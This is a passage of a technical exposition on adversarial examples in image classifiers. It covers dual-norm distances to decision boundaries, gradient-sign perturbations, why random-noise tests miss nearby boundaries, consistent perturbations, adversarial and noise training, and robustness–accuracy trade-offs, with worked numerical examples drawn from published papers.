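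|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 4 | 2 | (0, −2, 0) | (2, 1, 7) |
| l2 | 5 | 1.6 | (−0.96, −1.28, 0) | (1.04, 1.72, 7) |
| l-infinity | 7 | 1.14 | (−1.14, −1.14, 0) | (0.86, 1.86, 7) |

The sizes in different rows can't be compared, because each row uses a different measure. Tanay and Griffin call the l-infinity norm a reasonable but arbitrary choice for images. The norm gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel as to a change of the same amount in every pixel, although a person would find the second far more noticeable.

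Real inputs also have limits that these norms don't include. If feature j can change by at most c_j, the score can change by at most the sum of all the c_j|w_j|, and a flip is possible only if that sum exceeds |s|. In the example, if the first feature can change by at most 1 and the second by at most 0.5, the score can change by at most 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5. That is less than 8, so no permitted change flips the decision. Pixels have a fixed range, and a black pixel can't get darker, so for images |s|/‖w‖* is only a lower bound on the smallest change.

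With several classes, the distance to each rival is the gap between its score and the winner's, divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors. The shortest of these distances is the size of the smallest change that flips the decision. Which rival is nearest can depend on the norm. Suppose the winning class leads rivals A and B by 1 each, with weight differences of (3, 0) for A and (2, 2) for B. A is nearer in l2, where the distances are 0.333 for A and 0.354 for B, but B is nearer in l-infinity, where its distance falls to 0.25 and A's stays at 0.333.

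### The linear explanation

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that image-recognition networks misclassify pictures after changes too small for a person to see. They suggested that small pockets of the wrong class might lie close to every image. Tanay and Griffin illustrate the idea with a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers and is wrong only about rational ones. A number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier passes any test on random numbers, yet every number has misclassified neighbours arbitrarily close to it. The analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a classifier.

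In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples need no unusual explanation, because linear classifiers are vulnerable to them too. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. A sensible classifier shouldn't respond if every pixel changes by less than that, so Goodfellow et al. measure changes in the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any pixel.

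Suppose the n weights have an average absolute value of m. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign then raises the score by ε‖w‖₁ = εmn. Each pixel changes by only ε, but the effect on the score grows with n, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one in high dimensions. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", since the score depends only on the signal along the weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

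A logistic regression distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With pixel values between 0 and 1, moving every pixel by 0.25 according to the signs of the weights raised the error rate to 99%. The change is easy to see, but the images are nearly black and white, and people can still read them. A change of the same size raised the error rate of a softmax classifier for all ten digits to 99.9%.

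For a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced w with the gradient of the training loss at the image and moved each pixel by ε according to the gradient's sign. This fast gradient sign method finds the worst possible change for logistic regression, but for a network it does so only if the network is close to linear around the image. They expected this to be roughly true, because designers favour nearly linear components, which are easier to train. One network misclassified 89.4% of the digits changed in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. GoogLeNet, a large network for photographs, gave a different answer for one picture after its pixels were moved by the smallest step of the 8-bit scale.

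They took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence that linearity is the cause. This evidence is indirect, because a method can succeed even if the assumption behind it is only partly right. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the assumption directly. It studies networks that are linear within each of many regions, and counts the regions that straight paths cross. Paths in the gradient-sign direction crossed significantly more regions than paths in random directions, and an image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, so the networks are not strictly linear between the two. A linear approximation could still be good, though, because the region count doesn't measure how much the slope changes from one region to the next.

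None of this affects the result for linear classifiers, where the sign formula is exact.

### Chosen changes and random noise

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so d = 3,072. Suppose a linear classifier for such images has a weight vector w of length one whose entries all have the same absolute value. Each weight is then ±1/√3072, or about ±0.018. An input with a score of 1 lies at an l2 distance of 1 from the boundary.

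The smallest l2 change is to subtract w from the input, which moves every coordinate by 0.018. The l-infinity formula gives the same change here, since ‖w‖₁ = √3072 ≈ 55.4 and 1/55.4 ≈ 0.018. If the input values run from 0 to 1, this is less than five of the 255 steps on the 8-bit scale.

If we instead add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, the score shifts by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖ = σ. The decision flips if this shift is below −1. With σ = 0.5, that is more than two standard deviations below zero, which happens 2.3% of the time. But across 3,072 coordinates, this noise has a length of about 0.5 × 55.4 ≈ 28, which is 28 times the length of the chosen change and enough to obscure most pictures. If the noise were only as long as the chosen change, a flip would need a shift of 55 standard deviations.

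Only about 1/√d of the noise's length lies along the normal, as with the random changes discussed under the swap test. So the length of noise needed for a given flip rate grows with √d, whatever the weights are.

In the l-infinity norm, the advantage of choosing the sign of each coordinate's change depends on how the weights are distributed. Moving every coordinate by ε with random signs shifts the score by about ε‖w‖, while matching the signs to the weights shifts it by ε‖w‖₁. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖ is √d when all weights have the same size, and 1 when only one weight is nonzero. If a classifier depends on a single pixel, an attacker gains almost nothing by choosing signs, because a random sign is right half the time.

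### Attackers with fewer directions

Some attackers can't search every direction. Someone who can only submit inputs and observe the answers, for instance, might try a small set of directions to save on queries. Suppose the attacker's changes must lie in a k-dimensional subspace V. The part of w at right angles to V has no influence on those changes, so the best one points along w_V, the projection of w onto V, and its length is

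|s| / ‖w_V‖

If w is perpendicular to V, no change in V flips the decision.

For a random V, w_V has on average k/d of the squared length of w, by the symmetry argument from the swap test. The length of w_V is then about √(k/d) times that of w, so the smallest change that flips the decision is about √(d/k) times as long as the unrestricted one. In the 3,072-dimensional example, where the unrestricted change has length 1, an attacker limited to 768 random directions needs a change of length about 2. With 192 directions the length is about 4, and with 48 it is about 8. Even with 48 directions, which excludes 98% of the dimensions, the change is much shorter than the noise of length 28.

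These are typical values. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) bounds the probability that a draw falls far below them. The ratio ‖w_V‖/‖w‖ is at least √(k/d) − t with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t²d/2). For 192 directions out of 3,072 and t = 0.05, the ratio is at least 0.2 in more than 95% of draws, so the attacker rarely needs a change longer than 5.

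For a flat boundary, restricting the attacker to the subspace V has the same effect as shrinking the allowed size of the change. An attacker who can make changes of length ε within V can flip exactly those inputs that lie within ε‖w_V‖/‖w‖ of the boundary. Dohmatob and colleagues credit an earlier thesis by Guo with analyzing random subspaces for flat boundaries, and they extend the analysis to smooth and nearly flat boundaries, including those of some neural networks. On simulated data and on a network that separates the digits 0 and 8, attackers could flip at least as large a share of inputs as the formulas guarantee.

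Practical attacks had already suggested that changing an input along a few directions is enough to flip a decision. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an attack on photographs with about 150,000 values each that succeeded more than 98% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values. If the boundary were flat and those values behaved like a random subspace, the smallest change that flips the decision would be about 9.5 times as long as it would be if every value could change.

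Adding a change η to an input shifts its score by w·η, which is the same for every input. A change that lowers the score by 1 therefore flips every positive input with a score below 1. An attacker who knows w can compute η once and add it to any image.

### Why noise tests miss a nearby boundary

A developer might test a classifier by adding noise to its inputs and counting how often the decision changes. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, a paper they revised in 2024, show how badly this can fail. Take an input at distance ε from a flat boundary in n dimensions and draw points uniformly from a ball of radius δ around it, where δ is at least ε. The probability that a point falls on the other side is at most

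½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

The expression in brackets is less than 1, so for a fixed ratio of δ to ε the bound shrinks exponentially as n grows. With 3,072 dimensions, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ if the ball's radius is five times the distance, and about 10⁻⁷ if it is ten times the distance.

Sutton and colleagues then ran the comparison on neural networks. For three sets of small images, they trained a separate network to distinguish each pair of classes. For each image, they tried steps of increasing length along the gradient of the loss until the network misclassified it, and called the image susceptible if a step of length 5 or less was enough. They then drew 2,000 random changes to each susceptible image from a ball several times as large as the successful step. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used two existing networks, ResNet50 and VGG19.

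| Images | Input dimensions | Susceptible to a chosen change | Of these, flipped by noise up to 5 times as large | Flipped by noise up to 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | Not computed | 2.5% |
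| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | Not computed | 1.4% |

The noise columns count an image as flipped if at least one of the 2,000 draws changed the decision. All figures are for images not used in training. Figures for the three small-image sets are medians over selected pairs of classes. On CIFAR-10, the share of susceptible images ranged from 70% for the pair of frogs and ships to 99.8% for the pair of cats and dogs. In one example, a step of length 1.94 made a network misclassify a cat, but only 83 of the 2,000 random changes did the same, though each was about ten times as long.

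VGG19 dates from 2014 and ResNet50 from 2015, and the networks for small images are smaller variants of VGG19. The results show that noise can miss a nearby boundary in ordinary image classifiers, but the percentages may not hold for current models.

The flat theorem also predicts far fewer flips than the networks produced. If each draw from the larger ball had a one-in-ten-million chance of crossing the boundary, 2,000 draws would flip at most 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images, but they flipped 40.6%. Sutton and colleagues searched only along the gradient, so the boundary may be closer in some other direction. It may also bend towards the image farther out. Either way, these networks' boundaries are not flat at such distances. The theorem still correctly predicts that noise is much weaker than a chosen change and is weakest for the largest images.

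Sutton and colleagues conclude that any method relying on random noise to detect sensitivity needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. This is true if the length of the noise is a fixed multiple of the distance to the boundary. With longer noise, a flat boundary is easy to locate. In the earlier example, noise with σ = 0.5 flips 2.3% of draws, so the boundary is two standard deviations away, at a distance of 1. A few thousand draws give a good estimate of that rate. This is harder to do for a network, because its boundary would have to stay flat across a cloud of noise 28 units in radius.

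The result also requires a gap between the data and the boundary that doesn't shrink as the dimension grows. Sutton and colleagues show this with data that fills two half-balls whose flat faces meet at the boundary. In high dimensions, most of a half-ball's volume lies within about 1/√n of its flat face. Noise of a fixed length also shifts an input along the normal by about 1/√n, so the share of inputs it flips stays steady as the dimension grows. A clear margin, which developers normally want, stops noise from revealing the boundary.

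Training with random noise gives little protection against these changes, for the same reason that random noise is a weak test. When Goodfellow and colleagues retrained their digit network with random changes of a fixed size added to every pixel, its error rate on sign-perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 86.2%. Sutton and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with noise of up to 0.5 in every colour value. Across the same pairs of classes, median accuracy fell from 95.8% to 88.8%, and the median share of susceptible images rose from 90% to 98%.

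### Does high dimension make a classifier fragile?

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a linear model can have adversarial perturbations if its input has enough dimensions. Two simple cases show that this depends on what the extra dimensions contain.

In the first case, the data are isotropic (spread equally in all directions) and every input has length one. By the same symmetry argument, inputs lie about 1/√d from any hyperplane through the origin. With 3,072 dimensions, this distance is 0.018, so changing an input by 1.8% of its length is typically enough to reach the boundary, and with 100 times as many dimensions a change of 0.18% is enough.

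In the second case, a larger image contains k copies of each original pixel, and each copy has the original weight. The score becomes k times as large, if the bias is also multiplied by k, and so does ‖w‖₁. Their ratio, the l-infinity distance, doesn't change. The l2 distance grows by a factor of √k, but so does the length of every input, so relative to input length it doesn't change either. By both measures, adding pixels this way doesn't make the decision more fragile, however many are added.

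Tanay and Griffin's objection to the linear explanation rests on the second case. They argue that a chosen change of εmn looks large only in isolation, because the score w·x also grows with n if the distributions of weights and pixel values stay the same. The ratio of the change to the score is then constant.

Which side is right depends on how much the terms of the score cancel. Suppose there is no bias, all weights have absolute value m and all features are 1 or −1. Each term w_jx_j is then m or −m. If a fraction p of the terms are positive, the score is (2p − 1)mn, and the sign perturbation that cancels it has size

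ε = 2p − 1

The distance depends on the number of dimensions only through p, the fraction of terms that are positive. If p is 60%, the input is 0.2 from the boundary in l-infinity, whether it has ten features or ten million. Copying features leaves p unchanged, so the distance stays the same. In isotropic data, the signs are nearly independent and about equally likely to be positive or negative, so p is typically within about 1/(2√n) of one half and gets closer as n grows. In the earlier 3,072-dimensional example, the change of 0.018 per coordinate corresponds to p = 50.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds if new dimensions add features whose contributions mostly cancel, and Tanay and Griffin's holds if they repeat existing evidence.

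Raising an image's resolution is close to copying its pixels, because neighbouring pixels are so alike. Tanay and Griffin enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 by interpolation, added slight noise to both versions and trained a support vector machine on each. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and their weight vectors looked alike. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took an l2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was 0.164 for the small images and 0.155 for the large ones, so it stayed almost the same with 51 times as many pixels. The experiment is good evidence about resolution, but it doesn't test what happens when the extra dimensions carry new content.

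Their artificial half-noise images, described earlier, similarly show that high dimension and a linear score together are not enough for fragility. The images have 10,000 dimensions, but reaching the boundary means changing each of the 5,000 pixels in the right half by 0.5, from black or white to mid-grey. Going equally far past the boundary produces a genuine image of the other class.

Tanay and Griffin also give a condition that covers both simple cases. Let σ be the standard deviation of one class's signed distances from the boundary. Unless the class has strong outliers, many of its inputs are more than σ closer to the boundary than the average. If the classifier gets at least some of those right, the average distance must exceed σ. So an accurate classifier's boundary can lie close to a class only if the class varies little in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. In isotropic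 data of length one, σ is 1/√d in every direction, so the boundary can be very close when d is large. Copying pixels multiplies σ and the inputs' lengths by the same factor, so it doesn't allow the boundary to be any closer relative to those lengths.

In high dimensions, a classifier's boundary can lie close to most inputs without causing the errors that would make it unusable in low dimensions. Sutton and colleagues analyse two classes that fill overlapping balls of radius one, with the boundary halfway between the centres. If each centre is 0.1 from the boundary, the classifier gets about 44% of inputs wrong in two dimensions but fewer than 1% wrong in 784, because almost all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to the plane through its centre parallel to the boundary. The typical input in 784 dimensions is only about 0.1 from the boundary, compared with about 0.4 in two dimensions, but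 a test of accuracy would not reveal the problem.

Goodfellow and colleagues agree with Tanay and Griffin that a flat boundary can produce adversarial perturbations without any pockets of the wrong class, and that random noise is rarely adversarial. They disagree about why the boundary is close to the data. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a linear model and high dimension are enough, while Tanay and Griffin argue that the boundary must also tilt along directions in which the data vary little.

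They also disagree about how much the 3s and 7s reveal about deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues write that the perturbation for their logistic regression has no recognisable connection to the two digits. Tanay and Griffin think the weights look like a blurred average 3 minus an average 7, much like the normal of the nearest-centroid rule. The digit perturbation is also plainly visible because it changes each pixel by a quarter of the full range, while the one that fooled GoogLeNet changed each pixel by a single 8-bit step and looked like fine-grained noise. Tanay and Griffin's resolution experiment suggests that larger images alone can't account for that difference, so a linear classifier on digits is weak evidence for why networks fail on changes that people can't see.

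## Separating mistaken from real sensitivity, and training against it

A decision boundary can be correct even when it lies close to an image. If a small change to the image really turns a 3 into a 7, the classifier's decision should change too. The change in decision is a mistake only when the true class stays the same, so identifying mistakes requires a way to determine the true class as well as the classifier's weights.

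### When a flip is a mistake

Suppose an input's true class depends on a true score w*·x in the same way that the classifier's decision depends on its own score ŵ·x, with no bias in either. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) call a perturbation consistent if it flips the classifier's decision but leaves the true score unchanged.

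A change η leaves the true score unchanged when w*·η = 0, so an attacker who wants a consistent perturbation can only move at right angles to w*. This is a restricted attacker of the kind described earlier, and only the part of ŵ at right angles to w* affects the result. If ŵ⊥ is that part, a consistent perturbation of l2 size at most ε exists exactly when

ε‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ·x|

with a vanishingly longer step needed in the case of equality, to get past the boundary.

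Let w* = (1, 0) and ŵ = (0.8, 0.6), and take an input x with ŵ·x = 0.3. Since ŵ has length 1, x is 0.3 from the classifier's boundary, and the shortest change that reaches the boundary is (−0.24, −0.18). That change also lowers the true score by 0.24. The part of ŵ at right angles to w* is (0, 0.6), so the smallest consistent change, which reaches the boundary without changing the true score, is (0, −0.5), with length 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

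In the l2 norm, the consistent distance is always the ordinary distance divided by the sine of the angle between ŵ and w*. The angle in the example is 37 degrees. At 10 degrees, a consistent perturbation would have to be 5.8 times as long as an unrestricted one, and at zero degrees none exists.

Keeping the true score fixed is a stricter condition than keeping the true class fixed. The inputs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.3) both have a classifier score of 0.3, and their true class is positive. Adding (−0.24, −0.18) moves both to the classifier's boundary. The first then has a true score of 0.06, so a flip there would be a mistake. The second has a true score of −0.09, so its true class has changed and a flip would be correct. To fool the classifier on the second input without changing its true class, an attacker needs a change of length 0.335, which is between the ordinary distance and the consistent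 one. Counting only consistent perturbations therefore understates how often a classifier can be fooled, while counting every flip overstates it.

For other norms, the dual norm of the perpendicular part can overstate how much the classifier's score can change while the true score stays fixed. With w* = (2, 1) and ŵ = (1, 1), the perpendicular part of ŵ is (−0.2, 0.4), whose absolute values add up to 0.6. But every change that keeps the true score fixed is a multiple of (1, −2). If no coordinate can move by more than 1, the largest such change is (0.5, −1), which changes the classifier's score by only 0.5. Vilucchio and colleagues get the correct value by subtracting from ŵ the multiple of w* that minimizes the dual norm of the remainder. Here, subtracting half of w* leaves (0, 0.5), whose dual norm is 0.5.

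### How common consistent perturbations are

For Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the score ŵ·x is Gaussian too, with standard deviation √(ŵ·Σŵ). A consistent perturbation exists whenever the score is closer to zero than ε‖ŵ⊥‖, so

probability = 2Φ(ε‖ŵ⊥‖ / √(ŵ·Σŵ)) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. In the two-feature example, if the features are independent with variance 1 and ε is 0.5, the probability is 2Φ(0.3) − 1, or 24%. Without the consistency condition it is 38%.

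The covariance matters because weight on a low-variance feature adds to ‖ŵ⊥‖ without adding much to the spread of the scores. Lowering the second feature's variance to 0.01 raises the probability from 24% to 29%. Vilucchio and colleagues find the same pattern in higher dimensions. Of two classifiers equally aligned with w*, the one whose misplaced weight lies on lower-variance directions is more vulnerable. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries.

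High accuracy offers little protection if the data are isotropic. In that case, and without label noise, the classifier's error rate is the angle between ŵ and w* divided by 180 degrees, because the errors fall in the two wedges between the boundaries. A 99% accurate classifier is off by only 1.8 degrees. If its inputs have 150,528 dimensions, like the ImageNet photographs above, and a typical length of one, the formula gives a 46% chance that a change of length 0.05 can flip the decision consistently. Real photographs are far from isotropic, so this figure illustrates the mechanism and isn't an estimate for them.

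More training data reduces the angle. Vilucchio and colleagues calculate that, with more data, the error rate under consistent perturbations falls faster than the error rate under arbitrary ones. But if the true weights can take any continuous values, even the best possible estimate from a finite sample is slightly misaligned with them. Exact recovery is possible in some cases where the true weights are discrete or sparse.

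### Extra features

Vilucchio and colleagues also examine overparameterisation, the use of more adjustable weights than the task requires. In their model, d hidden quantities determine the class, and the classifier receives p noisy features computed from them. The attacker changes the hidden quantities.

Consistent robust error and consistent boundary error respond differently to extra features. Consistent robust error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong before or after a consistent change. Consistent boundary error counts only the inputs that it gets right before the change and wrong after, so the two rates differ by the ordinary error rate.

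With well-tuned robust training, moderately increasing the number of features per training example lowers the consistent robust error but slightly raises the boundary error. The robust error falls because the extra features prevent more ordinary mistakes than they create vulnerable inputs. Both trends reverse when the number of features becomes extremely large, and no single number is best for every amount of data. Vilucchio and colleagues suggest that this could explain why experiments on large networks disagree about overparameterisation.

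These results assume Gaussian inputs, a number of examples that grows in proportion to the dimension, and features fixed in advance, whereas a deep network learns its own features. A small two-layer network trained on the same artificial data showed the same trends, which is mild evidence that they don't depend on the classifier being linear. A more basic problem is that the criterion requires w*, which is unknown whenever a classifier needs to be trained.

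### Weights that point out of the data

The data can partly substitute for the missing w*. If real inputs vary in only some directions, a change perpendicular to all of them moves an input away from the examples of every class. Such a change doesn't make a cat more like a dog, so if it flips the classifier's decision, the flip is probably a mistake.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) attributes much of the vulnerability of classifiers to codimension, the number of directions in input space that the data leave unused. To withstand every change up to size ε, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the data. This tube has as many dimensions as the input space, even when the data have far fewer, so a boundary can classify all the data correctly and still cut through the tube.

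We can calculate the size of the problem for a linear classifier by splitting w into a part within the span of the data and a part w_off at right angles to it. The shortest change at right angles to the data that reaches the boundary has length |s|/‖w_off‖, where s is the score. In the earlier example with an unused third feature, the score was 13.8 and the third weight was still 0.5 after training, so this length is 27.6.

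Suppose the starting weights are random with variance 1/d each, a common choice for the first layer of a network. If the data leave ℓ of the d dimensions unused, w_off has length about √(ℓ/d), so the off-data distance is about |s|√(d/ℓ). This distance shrinks as the data occupy fewer dimensions, but never falls much below |s|.

Melamed and colleagues prove a bound with the same factor, √(d/ℓ), for two-layer networks, and show that a single off-data direction can flip the classification of many inputs. Their proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)ln(m²d), where m is the number of hidden units. For inputs with 3,072 dimensions, this allows at most eight hidden units. The theorem therefore shows that the mechanism exists, but gives little indication of how much it contributes in networks of practical size.

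With real data, it is also unclear which directions count as unused. According to Melamed and colleagues, 98 principal components account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 216 account for 95%, so either 2,974 or 2,856 of the 3,072 dimensions are off-data, depending on the cut-off. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) points out that ℓ can't be calculated exactly for real datasets, and that principal components can miss off-data directions when the data are curved. For example, points on a circle vary along only one dimension near any given point, but their principal components span the whole plane.

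*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) handles curvature by using an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to approximate the set of natural images near a given picture. An adversarial perturbation can then be split into a part along that set and a part that leaves it. In one example, the perturbation makes a network classify an 8 as a 2. The part along the set is small and darkens the strokes that close the 8's two loops, as a person might do to draw a 2. The part that leaves the set is larger and hard to interpret. A single perturbation can therefore exploit both real and mistaken sensitivity. The evidence consists of example pictures, and the accuracy of the split depends on how well the autoencoder approximates the set.

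### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training replaces each training example with the most damaging version an attacker could produce, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on that version. A formula gives this version for a linear classifier, but finding it for a neural network takes a search at every step.

As before, let m = y(w·x + b), and let D be the dual norm of w, so that the worst change of size ε lowers m by εD. If the loss L falls as m rises, the worst loss the attacker can cause is

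L(m − εD)

Adversarial training of a linear classifier is therefore ordinary training with εD subtracted from every m. In the first worked example, w = (3, 4, 0) and the input (2, 3, 7) scored 8. With ε = 0.5, the worst-case score is 6 for an l1 attacker, 5.5 for l2 and 4.5 for l-infinity.

The subtraction resembles a penalty on large weights, but it doesn't stop the weights from growing once the data are well separated. An example's distance from the boundary is m/D, so the worst-case value of m is D × (distance − ε). If every example can be more than ε from the boundary, making all the weights larger still lowers the loss. In that case, adversarial training changes the direction of w, because a boundary within ε of some example leaves that example with a high loss.

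Adversarial training with an l2 attacker also removes the part of the initial weights that ordinary gradient descent never corrects, which lies in directions where the data don't vary. For each example, the gradient step adds a multiple of yx − εw/‖w‖ instead of a multiple of yx. The second term shrinks w in every direction, including those where the data don't vary. The shrinking slows as the loss approaches zero, so some of the initial weights may remain in those directions if training is short.

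Vilucchio and colleagues recommend penalising the dual norm of ŵ because it is an upper bound on the part of ŵ that makes consistent perturbations possible. The penalty helps only if it changes the direction of ŵ. Halving all the weights halves both sides of their criterion, so the same inputs remain vulnerable.

That direction depends on the attacker's norm. Suppose one training example has a first feature of 2 and 100 other features equal to 1, and a second example has all the signs reversed. A boundary through the origin could use all the features in proportion to their values, or only the first.

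| Weights | l2 distance | l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the example | 10.2 | 1.02 |
| First feature only | 2 | 2 |

Each choice is the best possible in one norm and much worse in the other. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar result for two classes on concentric spheres, where the boundary that best resists l-infinity changes comes close to the inner sphere in l2 distance as the dimension grows. A well-known image classifier trained against l-infinity changes fell to 35% accuracy under l2 attacks, which other researchers had called overfitting. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use their result to argue that the classifier had learned to resist the changes it was trained against.

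They also argue that adversarial training needs unrealistic amounts of data, because small balls around the training examples cover little of the tube around all possible data. This objection is weaker for linear classifiers, because their decision regions are convex. If a linear classifier is right on the balls around two examples of a class, it is right everywhere between those balls.

### Training with noise

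Adding random noise to the training inputs is cheaper than searching for the worst change. With squared loss, its effect on a linear model is exact. Let r = w·x + b − y be the error on an example, and let ξ be noise with mean zero and variance σ² in each feature, independent across features. The average loss over the noise is

average of (r + w·ξ)² = r² + σ²‖w‖²

The cross term 2r(w·ξ) averages to zero, and the variance of w·ξ is σ²‖w‖². On average, training on noisy inputs is therefore equivalent to training on clean inputs with an l2 penalty of strength σ².

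With plenty of data, fitting labels of 1 and −1 with squared loss gives Fisher's normal. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to the features adds σ² to each feature's variance, so the earlier table of regularised Fisher rules also describes training with noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to the row with 0.01 added to the variances.

Training with random noise penalizes large weights much less than training against attacks of the same length. The worst l2 change of length ε raises the squared loss from r² to (|r| + ε‖w‖)², which includes the term ε²‖w‖². Noise of typical length ε has variance ε²/d in each of the d features, so it adds only ε²‖w‖²/d on average. With 3,072 features, that is at most 1/3,072 of what the attack adds. A developer can compensate by using much larger noise, but this can also hide the features that distinguish the classes.

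Sutton and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with fresh noise added to every training image, drawn uniformly between −a and a for each colour value, and tested them on clean images. They tried three noise strengths, including the noise of up to 0.5 mentioned earlier. The table gives means over nine pairs of classes, whereas the earlier figures were medians. The test for susceptible images is the same as before.

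| Largest noise per colour value, a | Typical length of the noise | Accuracy | Susceptible images | Average length of the flipping step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 32 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 |

The strongest noise lowered accuracy by nine percentage points and left the share of susceptible images unchanged. Sutton and colleagues observe that the flipping steps seem to get longer as the noise increases. That holds among the networks trained with noise, but only the strongest noise produced longer steps than no noise, and the weakest nearly halved their length. They also warn that part of the increase may not be real, because a less accurate network misclassifies images near the boundary first, and those images then drop out of the average. Noise drawn from a ball of similar radius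 gave similar results.

These networks also used squared loss, but the penalty formula doesn't apply to them because their outputs aren't linear in the input. The linear calculation doesn't predict that weak noise would bring the boundary closer.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

A classifier can also be fragile because it uses features that are informative but easy to change. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues analyse a simple case in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1.

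With d = 3,072 and η = 0.054, a single weak feature predicts the label with 52% accuracy. The average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√3072 = 0.018, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature against the label by 0.108, about a ninth of the feature's standard deviation, moves that mean from 0.054 to −0.054 and reduces the accuracy to 0.1%. A shift of this size can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

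No classifier of any kind can avoid this trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's error rate on clean inputs is at most δ, its accuracy under the attack is at most 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate on clean inputs is at most 76% accurate under attack.

The factor of 19 is 95% divided by 5%. After the attack, a positive input has the weak features of a negative one, but its strong feature is still positive 95% of the time. The same combination occurs naturally in the 5% of negative inputs whose strong feature is wrong. An accurate classifier must label those inputs negative, so it also labels the attacked positive inputs negative, and these make up a share of their class 19 times as large.

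The formula for adversarial training shows which weights remain after training. For an l-infinity attacker, D is the sum of the absolute weights. A positive weight v on a weak feature adds 0.054v to the average m, but the attacker can subtract εv. With ε = 0.108, the attacker can subtract twice what the weight adds, so training drives the weight to zero. The same weight on the strong feature adds 0.9v on average, and the attacker can still subtract only 0.108v, so training keeps it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a support vector machine trained in the ordinary way on this kind of data is over 99% accurate on clean inputs and under 1% accurate under attack. The adversarially trained version is as accurate as the strong feature alone, both on clean inputs and under attack.

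Giving up the weak features would be a mistake against a weaker attacker, because those features alone are more accurate than the strong feature until the shift reaches about 0.024.

Whether the flips in this example are mistakes depends on how the true label is defined. One definition is the class that is more probable given the features. The log-odds of the positive class are 2.94 times the strong feature plus 0.108 times the sum of the weak ones. For a typical positive input they are about 21, and the attack lowers them to about −15, so the changed input belongs to the negative class with odds of over a million to one. If w* is the vector of weights in these log-odds, the most accurate classifier has ŵ parallel to w*, so no consistent perturbation exists and the sensitivity is real. The flip is a mistake only if the true label is the one the input had before the attack, or the one a person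 who doesn't notice the weak features would give it.

Tsipras and colleagues also looked for the pattern in handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. Leaving out the weakly correlated pixels made an ordinary classifier more robust, and putting more of them back raised its accuracy but made it less robust. When there were few training images, adversarial training raised accuracy on clean digits because it acted as regularisation. With the full training sets of digits and photographs, accuracy on clean images fell as the attacks used in training grew stronger.

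*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found similar evidence by comparing 18 networks for ImageNet photographs. According to a curve fitted to the results, the l-infinity size of a successful change is about 0.046 for a network with 60% accuracy and 0.016 for one with 80%. The study suggests that telling similar dog breeds apart requires more sensitivity, which also allows smaller perturbations to succeed. Part of that sensitivity is presumably real, since the breeds do differ in small details. The networks differed in design as well as accuracy, so the comparison can't show that accuracy itself caused the fragility.

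### When the trade-off disappears

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derive the best possible robust classifiers for Gaussian classes. For two equally common classes with the same spread in every direction, the most accurate boundary lies halfway between the class means and is also the most robust to an l2 attacker.

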